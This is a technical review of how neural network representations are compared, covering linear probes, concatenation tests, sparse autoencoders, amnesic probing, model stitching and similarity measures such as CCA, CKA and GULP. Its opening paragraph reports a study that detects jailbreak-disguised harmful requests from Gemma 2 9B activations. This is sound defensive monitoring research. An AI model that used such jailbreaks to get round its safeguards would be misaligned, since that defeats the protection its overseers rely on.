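At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe trained on the activations for 4,046 prompts had an AUROC of 1.0 on similar prompts and above 0.999 on prompts from new sources with new jailbreaks. Probes on small sets of latents did almost as well on similar prompts but worse on the new ones. Adding latents could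 not have measurably improved the probe on activations, because it was already nearly perfect on this task.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on similar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039. They took this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. The reconstruction does seem to lack some of this information, but the latents may still contain it. Every reconstructed activation is a weighted sum of latents, so the best linear probe on all the latents is at least as good as the best one on the reconstruction, and may be better.

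Researchers can check whether SAEs find the right features by testing them on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, the new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier SAEs on one benchmark but improved only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

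*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared SAEs with linear probes on artificial activations. It sampled two million activations and trained a probe to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Their average AUROC was 0.9999, so SAE latents could hardly have improved how the probes ranked the examples. These labels suit linear probes because each records whether a single feature is present. Latents could help more with a label that depends nonlinearly on several features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present.

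## What the test cannot show even with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the measured gains would have no sampling error, and a researcher would know the three optimal losses exactly. These losses could still be misleading about whether two networks have learned the same things, because a gain can be zero when the networks differ and positive when both represent the same concept.

### Information in combinations of features

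In the earlier example of two independent ±1 features whose product is the label, y = ab, the test reports that {a} and {b} carry equivalent information, although together they determine the label. A linear probe on both, with weights u and v and a constant t, has an expected squared loss of 1 + u² + v² + t², so it does best by outputting zero every time. (Accuracy behaves differently here. Answering +1 only when a + b is above 1 is right for three of the four combinations, but minimising squared loss or cross-entropy does not lead to this rule.)

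*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses a similar example to show that two variables that are useless separately can be useful together. The same thing happens with trained networks in *SynCo*, in the texture-and-colour task given earlier as an example of a tie at chance. Each input is a pair of images, and a fixed list matches each of ten textures with one of ten colours. The label records whether the texture in the first image matches the colour in the second. If every texture and every colour is equally common among matches and mismatches, neither the texture nor the colour alone helps predict the label, and a linear probe can only add their separate contributions.

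Linear probes scored at chance on the two separate representations joined together, but 77.58% on a representation computed from both images at once. *SynCo* also split this fused representation into the part that a linear map could predict from the separate representations and the residual. The predictable part scored 50.00% and the residual 87.24%. In further training runs that replaced the linear map with more flexible ones, the predictions of a two-layer network scored 59.75% and those of a four-layer transformer 71.47%. Since these maps received only the separate representations, those representations must have held usable information about the match that no linear probe could extract.

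The simplest remedy is to add products of features to the probe's input, as Guyon and Elisseeff recommend when features may depend on each other. Multiplying each feature of one ResNet-50 by each feature of another gives about 4.2 million products, so it is more practical to first reduce each representation to, say, 50 principal components, which gives 2,500 products.

If the joint probe is given products of features from the two networks, the probes on single networks must also be given products of their own features. Suppose both networks have the features a and b, and the label is ab. The joint probe predicts the label perfectly because multiplying the features of one network by those of the other yields ab. A linear probe on either network alone stays at chance, so the comparison would show a large gain from combining two identical representations.

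### Choosing a richer probe family

A small neural network can learn products such as ab itself. Zhang and Bottou chose linear probes to keep the theory simple and did not mean to imply that nonlinear classifiers would behave differently, but the y = ab example shows that nonlinear classifiers sometimes do behave differently.

The drawback of a stronger probe is that its success depends less on the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* using a made-up control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by recognising words and memorising their categories. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

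On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, but cut selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, from 26.0 points to 4.5. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, accuracy on the real task was 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

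Results on other tasks are harder to interpret, such as predicting which word governs each word in a sentence. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy on this task, against 89.0% for a simpler probe that multiplied pairs of features, but the two-layer probe's selectivity was 1.9 points, against 6.6. The two-layer probe may have extracted grammatical information that the simpler one did not, or it may have learned more of the grammar from the identities of the words. More data would not settle this, because it would help the two-layer probe do both.

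Choosing the simplest probe does not solve the problem. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that with a strict enough limit on the probe's complexity, the best representation for predicting a word's part of speech is a separate feature for each word in the vocabulary. With no limit, the results describe the sentence rather than the representation. They recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity and comparing the whole curves.

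The same approach works for the concatenation test, where one can measure the gain with linear probes, then with probes that have a hidden layer of about ten units, then with much larger ones. If the gain appears only with the small hidden layer, the useful information lies in simple combinations of features. If the gain appears with linear probes but not with larger ones, Φ2 probably contains the information in a form that takes more computation to extract.

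Nonlinear probes are also harder to train, because their training loss is generally not convex in the weights. Training may stop at a solution whose loss is well above the lowest possible for that family of probes. For most purposes the linear result should remain the main one, with nonlinear probes used as a check when the linear probe shows no gain.

### Gains from averaging out errors

A joint probe can have a lower loss than a probe on either network alone because it averages their errors, even when both networks represent exactly the same concept. This is one possible explanation of the gains between random seeds. Suppose the label a has variance 1 and the networks have the features a + e₁ and a + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors of variance 1. The best probe on either feature gives it a weight of 1/2 and has a loss of 1/2. The best joint probe gives each feature a weight of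 1/3 and has a loss of (1/3)² + 2(1/3)² = 1/3. Adding either network's feature to a probe on the other therefore lowers the loss by 1/6.

These errors are part of the features. For example, the background of a photograph can slightly change a unit's response to an animal's shape. A larger training set doesn't remove such errors, so the gain remains even with unlimited data.

By Definition 1, each representation contains information that the other lacks, which is reasonable because the second feature helps to locate a more precisely. Guyon and Elisseeff make the same point about two classes whose centres lie at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with independent errors of standard deviation 1 on each coordinate. Using both coordinates instead of one lowers the error rate from about 16% to 8%, and they conclude that such variables are "not truly redundant". But the first network has not learned a concept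 that the second has missed.

The gain from combining the two features depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, and the joint loss is (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ). If the errors are identical (ρ = 1), the loss stays at 1/2, so there is no gain. If they are exactly opposite (ρ = −1), they cancel and the loss is 0. A large gain can therefore come from two features that both measure the same thing badly.

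Adding copies of the second network helps show whether the first network lowers the loss by averaging out errors or by adding a new concept. With n features of the form a + e, all with independent errors, the joint loss is 1/(n + 1). Adding another such feature lowers the loss by 0.167 when there is one copy, but by only 0.008 when there are ten. If the first network instead represents a part of the label that none of the copies represents, that part of its gain remains however many copies we add.

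The check is imperfect because copies of one design may share errors. If the background affects all ten copies in the same way, adding more copies will not average that error out, but adding a network of another design might. A persistent gain is then evidence that the designs differ, but not necessarily that the added network encodes a new concept. When labels for the suspected concept exist, probing each network for it directly is a better test.

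### Is a linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

Alain and Bengio showed with random layers that untrained features can help a probe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from the classical result that a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input if it has enough random nonlinear features. Good probe accuracy therefore can't establish whether the probed quantities account for most of the variation in the features or are only a few of the many quantities mixed into them that a probe can read.

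A linear probe can recover the same quantities equally well from two networks even if those quantities explain much more of the variance in one network's features than in the other's. Reversing the probe, so that it predicts the features from the known quantities, measures this difference. One experiment used small simulated networks that received two hidden numbers in scrambled form. At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered the numbers almost perfectly from trained and untrained networks alike. In reverse, the two numbers explained 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained with weight decay, 78% for one trained without it, and about 20% for an untrained network.

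They then used drawings of people and animals in known positions to study DINOv3, the self-supervised vision transformer from the earlier comparisons. A linear probe on its 768 features predicted twelve coordinates with an average R² of 0.88. When the coordinates were used to predict the features instead, they explained 18% of the variance, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network. In one of the two drawing styles, the coordinates explained 35% as much variance as the best possible set of twelve quantities, compared with 5% for the untrained copy. Probes trained on one style and tested on the other also worked better with the trained network. The change of style reduced the correlation between predicted and true coordinates from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

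The argument about random features applies directly to the concatenation test. If Φ1 is wide enough, it could lower the loss even if its training taught it nothing relevant. Repeating the test with an untrained copy of the first network shows how much of the gain remains without training. The penalty on the copy's probe needs its own tuning. In the DINOv3 experiment, tuning raised the untrained copy's R² from 0.33 to 0.66, so an untuned probe would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of training. The trained network still had a clear advantage, especially for the small animals, so random features were far from sufficient at a width of 768.

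The reverse measure is less relevant because it depends on the scale of the features. Suppose a representation consists of a/10 and c, where a and c are independent with variance 1. The quantity a explains about 1% as much variance as the best single quantity could. If we multiply the first feature by ten, a explains as much as any single quantity could, although every linear probe does exactly as well as before. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that low scores rule out only one strong kind of linear representation, and that their measures give too little weight to features with small variance. Their results are a good reason not to infer that a network organises its inputs around a concept just because a probe can read that concept. They do not undermine the narrower claim tested by concatenation, that a feature makes information available to a linear probe.

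### Tasks that are too easy

The gain cannot exceed the room for improvement that Φ2 leaves. Two networks that both separate animals from vehicles perfectly will therefore show no gain on that label, even if only one of them can tell dog breeds apart. The result is correct for that label but is weak evidence that the networks carry the same information. Mislabelled examples can hide the fact that no improvement is possible, because both networks may have reached the lowest possible loss while that loss is still well above zero.

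Pimentel and colleagues found, for example, that linear probes at every level of complexity labelled parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish more accurately from simple representations that ignore context than from BERT. In English, a look-up table of labels seen in training was already 86% accurate, so context could add little.

The next task was to predict the whole grammatical tree of the sentence. Each representation's score was the area under its curve of accuracy against complexity. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27. These differences between the representations had not shown up on the easier task.

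A harder task or finer labels are usually the best remedy. In Zhang and Bottou's seed experiments, the gains were small on ImageNet and much larger on iNaturalist. But a gain on the harder task does not overturn a finding of equivalence on the original one, because the two tasks test for different information.

When many variables separate the classes perfectly, Guyon and Elisseeff suggest comparing the margin, the distance between the closest examples of opposite classes. The margin can break a tie on the original task, but it measures how widely the features separate the classes rather than whether they contain the information. Like the reverse measure, it also changes when the features are rescaled.

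### Information that a network does not use

A gain is a single number, so it does not show which feature produced it. If Φ1 improves car model recognition, it may have contributed the shape of the headlights or the typical background of a dealer's photographs. A researcher can find the examples whose loss fell most, guess what they share, and test that guess with new labels or edited images.

Even when we know which feature the probe detects, the network may not use it. For example, a network trained to predict a could have the representation {a, c} from the earlier table, with an output layer that gives c a weight of zero. Probing for the label c would show that {a, c} adds information to {a, d}, but changing c would not affect the network's output. The output weights are enough to check whether a classifier uses a feature at its last internal layer, but at earlier layers we have to change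 the activations and run the rest of the network.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's last layer and removed the directions it used. They repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT's output layer could still identify the words of the text, which it had done with about 94% accuracy before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

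| Property | Commonest class (%) | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |

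A probe could easily find where a phrase starts, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction, while removing part-of-speech information hurt it badly. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. However, when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3.

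A lack of effect can also mean that the removal was incomplete. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the method to models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the directions that predicted the correct answer barely changed the models' accuracy. The models almost certainly used that information, so the removal probably left other copies of it behind.

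*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with the representation (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy of y and we delete that copy, a new probe can read the second. Whether the network's performance suffers depends only on which copy it used. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one pre-trained model, deleting one direction lowered task accuracy by 0.02%, but removing directions until linear probes failed destroyed nearly all of it.

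Interventions can also show that a network uses only some of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used the latents of a sparse autoencoder to study a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the latents once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top latents. Removing the shared latents changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The study tested one probe in one model, but its method would suit any feature behind a concatenation gain.

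To apply these ideas to the concatenation test, one would take the part of Φ1 that a linear map cannot predict from Φ2 and remove the directions that help to predict the label, refitting the joint probe each time, until Φ1 adds nothing to Φ2. If this lowers the first network's own performance more than removing equally many random directions of similar variance does, the network was probably using something in the removed directions, though it might be a property that merely accompanies the label. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the removed property back as an extra input and retraining the output layer. This restored accuracy at predicting words when the property was part of speech, but only partly when it was grammatical relations.

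Linear removal leaves nonlinear forms of the information in place, but more flexible interventions have the same weakness as flexible probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that swaps part of a network's internal state between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The paper proved that if the map used to locate that part can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In its experiments, even language models with random weights matched perfectly on a task that required identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Evidence that a network uses a feature therefore also depends on a limit, chosen in advance, on how flexible the intervention can be.

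## Predicting one representation from the other, and stitching networks together

A concatenation gain is measured for one label, and two networks that match on that label may differ on another. Requiring zero gain on every label at once turns the test into a regression that predicts network A's features from network B's. Stitching feeds those predicted features into the remaining layers of network A.

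### Zero gain for every label

Suppose Φ1 = AΦ2 for some matrix A, so that every feature in Φ1 is a weighted sum of features in Φ2. A probe on the concatenation, with weights w on Φ1 and v on Φ2, computes w·AΦ2 + v·Φ2 = (Aᵀw + v)·Φ2, which is a probe on Φ2 alone. Adding Φ1 therefore cannot lower the optimal loss for any label, and Φ2 contains all the information in Φ1 in the sense of Definition 2.

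Conversely, suppose that adding Φ1 to Φ2 never lowers the optimal squared loss, whatever the label. Take one feature φ of Φ1 as the label. A probe on the concatenation predicts φ perfectly by giving φ a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0, so C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) = 0. Since adding Φ1 doesn't lower the loss, C*(Φ2) = 0 too. Some weighted sum of the features in Φ2 therefore equals φ with probability 1. Repeating the argument for each feature of Φ1 gives one row of weights per feature, and these rows form the matrix A.

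A regression for each feature of Φ1 therefore answers the question for every possible label. If the condition holds in both directions, each representation is a linear function of the other. Nielsen and colleagues proved this relation for models that meet their diversity condition and give identical probabilities. Separately trained networks are unlikely to satisfy it exactly, since one irrelevant feature that the other network lacks breaks it.

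### What R² measures and what it can miss

Because exact linear prediction is so rare, researchers report how close the regression comes. The usual score is

R²(Φ2→Φ1) = 1 − E‖Φ1 − AΦ2‖² / E‖Φ1 − E[Φ1]‖²

where A is now the best matrix for the prediction, Φ2 includes a constant feature, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares over all features. The numerator is the sum of the concatenation gains we get by using each feature of Φ1 in turn as the label. The denominator is the sum of the variances of those features. A score of 1 means zero gain for every label, and a score of 0 means that Φ2 predicts Φ1 no better than the mean does.

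The score depends on which representation is used to predict the other. If a and c are independent with variance 1, then {a, c} predicts {a} perfectly, but {a} predicts only half the variance of {a, c}. Almudévar and Ortega compute R² in both directions and keep the smaller value, so that a representation does not count as similar to another just because it contains it.

R² can be high even when one representation lacks a feature that a whole task depends on. Let a and c be uncorrelated with variance 1, let Φ2 be {a}, and let Φ1 consist of a + c/10 and a − c/10. Each feature of Φ1 has a variance of 1.01, of which a contributes 1, so R²(Φ2→Φ1) is 0.99. But c is five times the difference between the two features, so a probe on Φ1 predicts the label c with no loss, while a probe on Φ2 does no better than guessing the mean. Standardising the features would not help, because both already have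 the same variance and c lies in the small difference between them.

In a larger layer, more features can be unpredictable at the same R². With 2,048 standardised features, R² can be 0.999 even if two of them are completely unpredictable. The residual check described earlier tests whether the unpredicted part matters for a particular label.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* describes two ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise birds in photographs, some with a small pink square pasted on. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, and on no others. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it did not help distinguish them. Both networks classified about 34% of the test images correctly. A regression from the second network's activations predicted some of the first network's visual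 concepts well, but its predictions for the pink-square concept had almost no correlation with the true values. Averaging over all concepts would have diluted this difference, the only one the experimenters had built in. The study penalised the regression weights, so a faint trace of the square in the second network could have gone unnoticed.

A low R² is equally weak evidence that two networks differ on a given task. If Φ1 is {a, 10c} and Φ2 is {a}, R²(Φ2→Φ1) is only 0.01, yet the two are equivalent for predicting the label a. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and often found that one layer could replace the other with little loss of accuracy even though R² was low. As R² approached 1, the replacement almost always worked.

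### How stitching works

To find out whether one layer can replace another, researchers stitch two networks together. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and two groups developed it independently in 2021. Call the networks A and B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut both networks at some layer, usually the same one, and keep the front of A and the back of B. All their weights stay fixed.
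2. Insert a small trainable map between them. In convolutional networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. In transformers it is a linear map applied to each token.
3. Train only this map.
4. Compare the test accuracy or loss of the stitched network with that of B. The difference is the stitching penalty.

There are two common ways to train the map. Direct matching fits it by least squares to reproduce B's activations at the cut, the same regression used to compute R². Task-loss matching trains it so that the stitched network's final output is correct or agrees with B's.

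If R² is exactly 1, direct matching reproduces B's activations and the penalty is zero, whatever the rest of B computes. If the match is imperfect, B's later layers can amplify a small error. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a measure of how similar the representations' geometries are.

Fitting the map by least squares and training it on the task loss can produce different maps. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues started from the least-squares map and then trained it on the task loss. R² fell, since least squares had already maximized it, but the stitched network's predictions came closer to B's. When they forced the map through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss training beat the best least-squares map of the same size, so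 the directions that explain most of the variance were not the most useful ones for B's later layers.

### What stitching experiments found

Networks that differ only in their random seed usually stitch together well. Csiszárik and colleagues tested three convolutional designs, and in the worst case, a cut after the first layer of ResNet-20, the stitched network kept 80% of B's accuracy. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, reports stitching pairs of networks of several designs, trained on CIFAR-10, at every layer. Error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. It rose much more when the front was untrained, especially at later cuts, so the map was not simply learning the task by itself.

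Supervised and self-supervised networks also proved compatible. Bansal and colleagues stitched the fronts of ResNet-50 networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, using methods such as SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, to the back of a supervised ResNet-50. The penalty was at most about 5 points at any layer. In a smaller experiment with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was at most 3 points.

When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, its accuracy rose. The early layers of a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. The researchers concluded that good networks learn similar representations and that better networks learn better versions of them.

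Networks trained on different data are harder to stitch. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the front of the self-supervised DINOv2 to the back of SigLIP2, which was trained on images and captions, and tested the result on a satellite-image task. With the cut after layer 2 of 24, accuracy was 25.1% when they trained the map on the task loss alone. It was 51.7% when they first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the labels. A failed stitch may therefore reflect poor training of the map rather than incompatible features.

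Mai and colleagues used a map with a hidden layer and trained it on labelled satellite images, so the map itself could learn much of the task. To control for this, they also inserted the map into each individual network. The table gives the accuracies.

| Front → back | Cut after layer 6 (%) | Layer 14 (%) | Layer 22 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
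| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

Ordinary linear probes on the two networks reached 46.7% and 53.5%, while each network stitched to itself at layer 22 reached about 69%. The mixed networks scored only about 2 points higher than that, so most of the improvement at layer 22 comes from training the map. The mixed networks also beat both controls in most comparisons on photographs of animals and aircraft.

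A stitched network gets all its information about the image from the front network. When DINOv2's front works better with SigLIP2's last layers than with its own, SigLIP2's layers process the features more usefully. The result does not show that SigLIP2's features contain anything that DINOv2's lack. Mai and colleagues, however, read the extra points as a fusion of the two networks' complementary strengths.

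### A perfect stitch can hide a gain

Stitching tests whether B's later layers can work with A's features. The concatenation test checks whether a new probe does better with both sets of features than with one. The two tests can give different results even in a very simple case.

In the earlier example, the label is a + b, network A has the feature a, and network B has the feature b. B's output layer gives its feature a weight of 1, so B predicts b and has a squared loss of 1. Stitching A into B with a map that passes a through unchanged gives a network that predicts a, and its loss is also 1. The stitching penalty is therefore zero, and by symmetry it is zero in the other direction too, even though a probe on both features has zero loss.

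Stitching succeeds here because it compares only overall scores. The stitched network has lost b and gained a, which is worth exactly as much.

The same thing happens whenever the cut comes just before a linear output layer. A linear map followed by a linear output layer is a linear probe on A's features, and if the output layer has full rank, training the map can produce every such probe. If B's output layer is already optimal, the penalty in loss is therefore C*(Φ1) − C*(Φ2), which can be zero even when both concatenation gains are large.

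Almudévar and Ortega state that two representations add no information to each other exactly when each stitches perfectly into the other. The example above is a counterexample if a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about a + b, and the stitched networks also have a cross-entropy of one bit, but the two features together leave no uncertainty. For restricted probe families, Almudévar and Ortega equate the stitching penalty with conditional usable information, but the family they define contains only predictors that read one representation at a time. They measure the rise in loss after stitching, with any fall counted as zero.

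Trained networks seem to behave like the example. Bansal and colleagues stitched SimCLR to a supervised ResNet-50 with a small penalty. Yet in the earlier comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, averaging the outputs of two such networks raised accuracy by about 2 points. The two studies used different copies of the networks, so this evidence is suggestive but indirect.

Mai and colleagues come closer to a direct test, though they use a language model instead of a linear probe to read the features. The language model answered questions about images better when it received features from both CLIP and DINOv2. When the two networks shared their first 22 layers, joined by a stitch, and kept only the last layer separate, 45% of the improvement remained. When they shared 14 layers, 84% remained. Much of what the second network contributed evidently depended on its own earlier layers, which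 a stitch could only partly replace.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction when the cut is in the middle of a network. Suppose the label is the product ab, B's middle layer contains a and b, and its later layers multiply them. A's middle layer contains only noise. Linear probes cannot read the product, so the two layers count as equivalent under the concatenation test. Stitching A into B fails because the later layers need a and b. Stitching therefore detects a difference that the probes miss, and Bansal and colleagues recommend it for early layers partly because a linear probe can read so little there.

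### Criticism since 2024

The first warnings were that stitching could succeed between layers that ought to be different. In 2022, *Model Stitching*, by Hernandez and colleagues, reported that late layers could often be stitched into much earlier ones with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, turned this into a basic check by stitching the layers of a single network to one another and testing whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. With task-loss matching, only 64% of the layers of ResNet-18 and 24% of those of a small vision transformer passed, whereas every layer passed with direct matching.

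Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to activations that are unlike any the back of the network normally receives but happen to produce the right answers. The check is a little harsh, because when several layers keep nearly full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. But a score that barely separates distant layers is poor evidence that they represent the same things, and direct matching is a safer way to test that.

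Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, more directly challenged the inference that compatible representations share information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network had learned to identify only the colour, and another had learned to identify only the digit. The two networks stitched together were more accurate than the digit network alone.

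Smith and colleagues also joined the front of a network trained on plain patches of colour to the back of a network that classified grey digits. After they trained the map between them on the colour patches, with colours as labels, the stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. They then replaced the front with random vectors scattered around one centre per class. When they fed these into an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was under 5% at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the third and 100% after that.

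These last experiments depart from normal practice, because the back never learned the task on which the stitched network is tested. The result at the final cut also follows from the algebra, since the stitched network there is just a linear probe on well-separated clusters. The results at middle layers are more damaging, because they show that a trained back can sort almost any clear clusters into classes, whatever the clusters stand for.

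The concatenation test would not have done better on the original coloured digits, because colour and shape each predict the label almost perfectly there, so neither network could add much to the other. Exposing the difference would require test images in which colour and digit vary independently, or a different label, such as the slant of the handwriting. The concatenation test has the advantage that changing the label or the data requires only a new probe, whereas stitching always depends on what the back of B has learned to do.

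Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to fix the method instead. For each training image, they start from random noise and search for a synthetic image that the front network represents in almost the same way at the cut. They then train the map to reproduce the back network's normal response to the synthetic image. If the networks rely on the same cues, the back network responds similarly to the synthetic and original images, and the map also works on ordinary test images; otherwise, the map learns the wrong responses.

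They tested this on a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from coloured pixels added to the images in each class, and did little better than chance on unaltered images. Ordinary stitching into a normal CIFAR-10 network gave high agreement with that network's predictions at deep layers. With the synthetic images, agreement soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. It fell less when the front came from a self-supervised network, and less still when it came from a network that differed only in its random seed.

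The ordering is sensible, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The synthetic images don't look like photographs, and two networks could agree on every real image while responding differently to the synthetic ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs matched each other better than ordinary networks did, which suggests that part of the drop comes from quirks in how networks respond to unnatural inputs. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the score against.

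## How the test relates to CCA, CKA, Procrustes and GULP

Regression and stitching fit a map from one network to another, whereas CCA, CKA, Procrustes distance and GULP each give a single score that depends only on the covariances of the features. These scores need no labels and take little time to compute, but they are not reliable substitutes for the concatenation test, because the gain from concatenation can be large even when the similarity score is high, and there can be no gain when the score is low.

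### The four formulas

Let Φ1 and Φ2 have k₁ and k₂ features, each with its mean subtracted. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Σ₁₂ holds the covariances between the features of Φ1 and those of Φ2.

**CCA**, or canonical correlation analysis, finds the weighted sum of Φ1's features and the weighted sum of Φ2's features that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, which we can summarise as

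CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / √(k₁k₂) = tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₁₂Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁₂ᵀ) / √(k₁k₂)

If both representations have the same number of features, this is the mean squared correlation. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation changes neither this quantity nor the optimal probe loss.

**CKA**, or centred kernel alignment, has a linear version that compares the sizes of the covariances directly:

CKA = ‖Σ₁₂‖² / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖)

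Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a representation, reflecting it or multiplying all its features by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but multiplying only some features changes it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues popularized CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They objected that CCA ignores the difference between high- and low-variance directions, which makes trained and untrained networks look alike.

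**Procrustes distance** treats each representation as a cloud of points, one per input. It rotates and reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what separation remains:

P² = tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2‖Σ₁₂‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one representation has fewer features, we add columns of zeros. Researchers usually first scale each representation to a total variance of 1, so that P² runs from 0 to 2 and overall scale does not matter.

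**GULP** comes from Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, who designed it around linear probing. They scale each representation to a total variance of 1 and fit two ridge regressions to the same label, one on each representation, with the same penalty λ. If f₁ and f₂ are the resulting predictions, they define the squared distance as a worst case over regression tasks:

d² = max over labels of E[(f₁ − f₂)²]

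The maximum is over labels whose predictable part has a mean square of at most 1. To compute the distance, they use the formula

d² = tr(S₁²) + tr(S₂²) − 2 tr((Σ₁ + λI)⁻¹Σ₁₂(Σ₂ + λI)⁻¹Σ₁₂ᵀ)

with S₁ = (Σ₁ + λI)⁻¹Σ₁ and S₂ defined in the same way. With a positive λ, GULP ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale. With λ = 0 it ignores every invertible linear map and is CCA in another form, since d² = 2k(1 − CCA) for two representations of k features.

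The formula gives an upper bound on the worst case, not the worst case itself, because the proof moves the maximum inside an average, which can increase the result but not decrease it. A small GULP distance therefore still guarantees similar ridge predictions for every label. To see the gap, let a and b again be independent with variance 1, and compare {a} with {b} at λ = 0. A label whose covariances with a and b are β and γ leads to the predictions βa and γb. Their mean squared difference is β² + γ², which cannot exceed 1, but the formula gives 2. The formula is exactly a total over labels, and in this example the labels a and b contribute 1 each.

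### Agreement between probes on random labels

Three of the four measures can all be interpreted in terms of linear prediction. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved that CCA and CKA measure how well two linear readouts agree on average when the labels are random.

Let X be the matrix of Φ1's features, with one row for each of M inputs, and let z be the list of their labels. The readout weights w maximise

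(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the labels, and the second penalises large weights in a way that depends on the matrix G. With G = Σ₁ the result is ordinary least squares, and with G = Σ₁ + λI it is ridge regression. The derivation then takes four steps:

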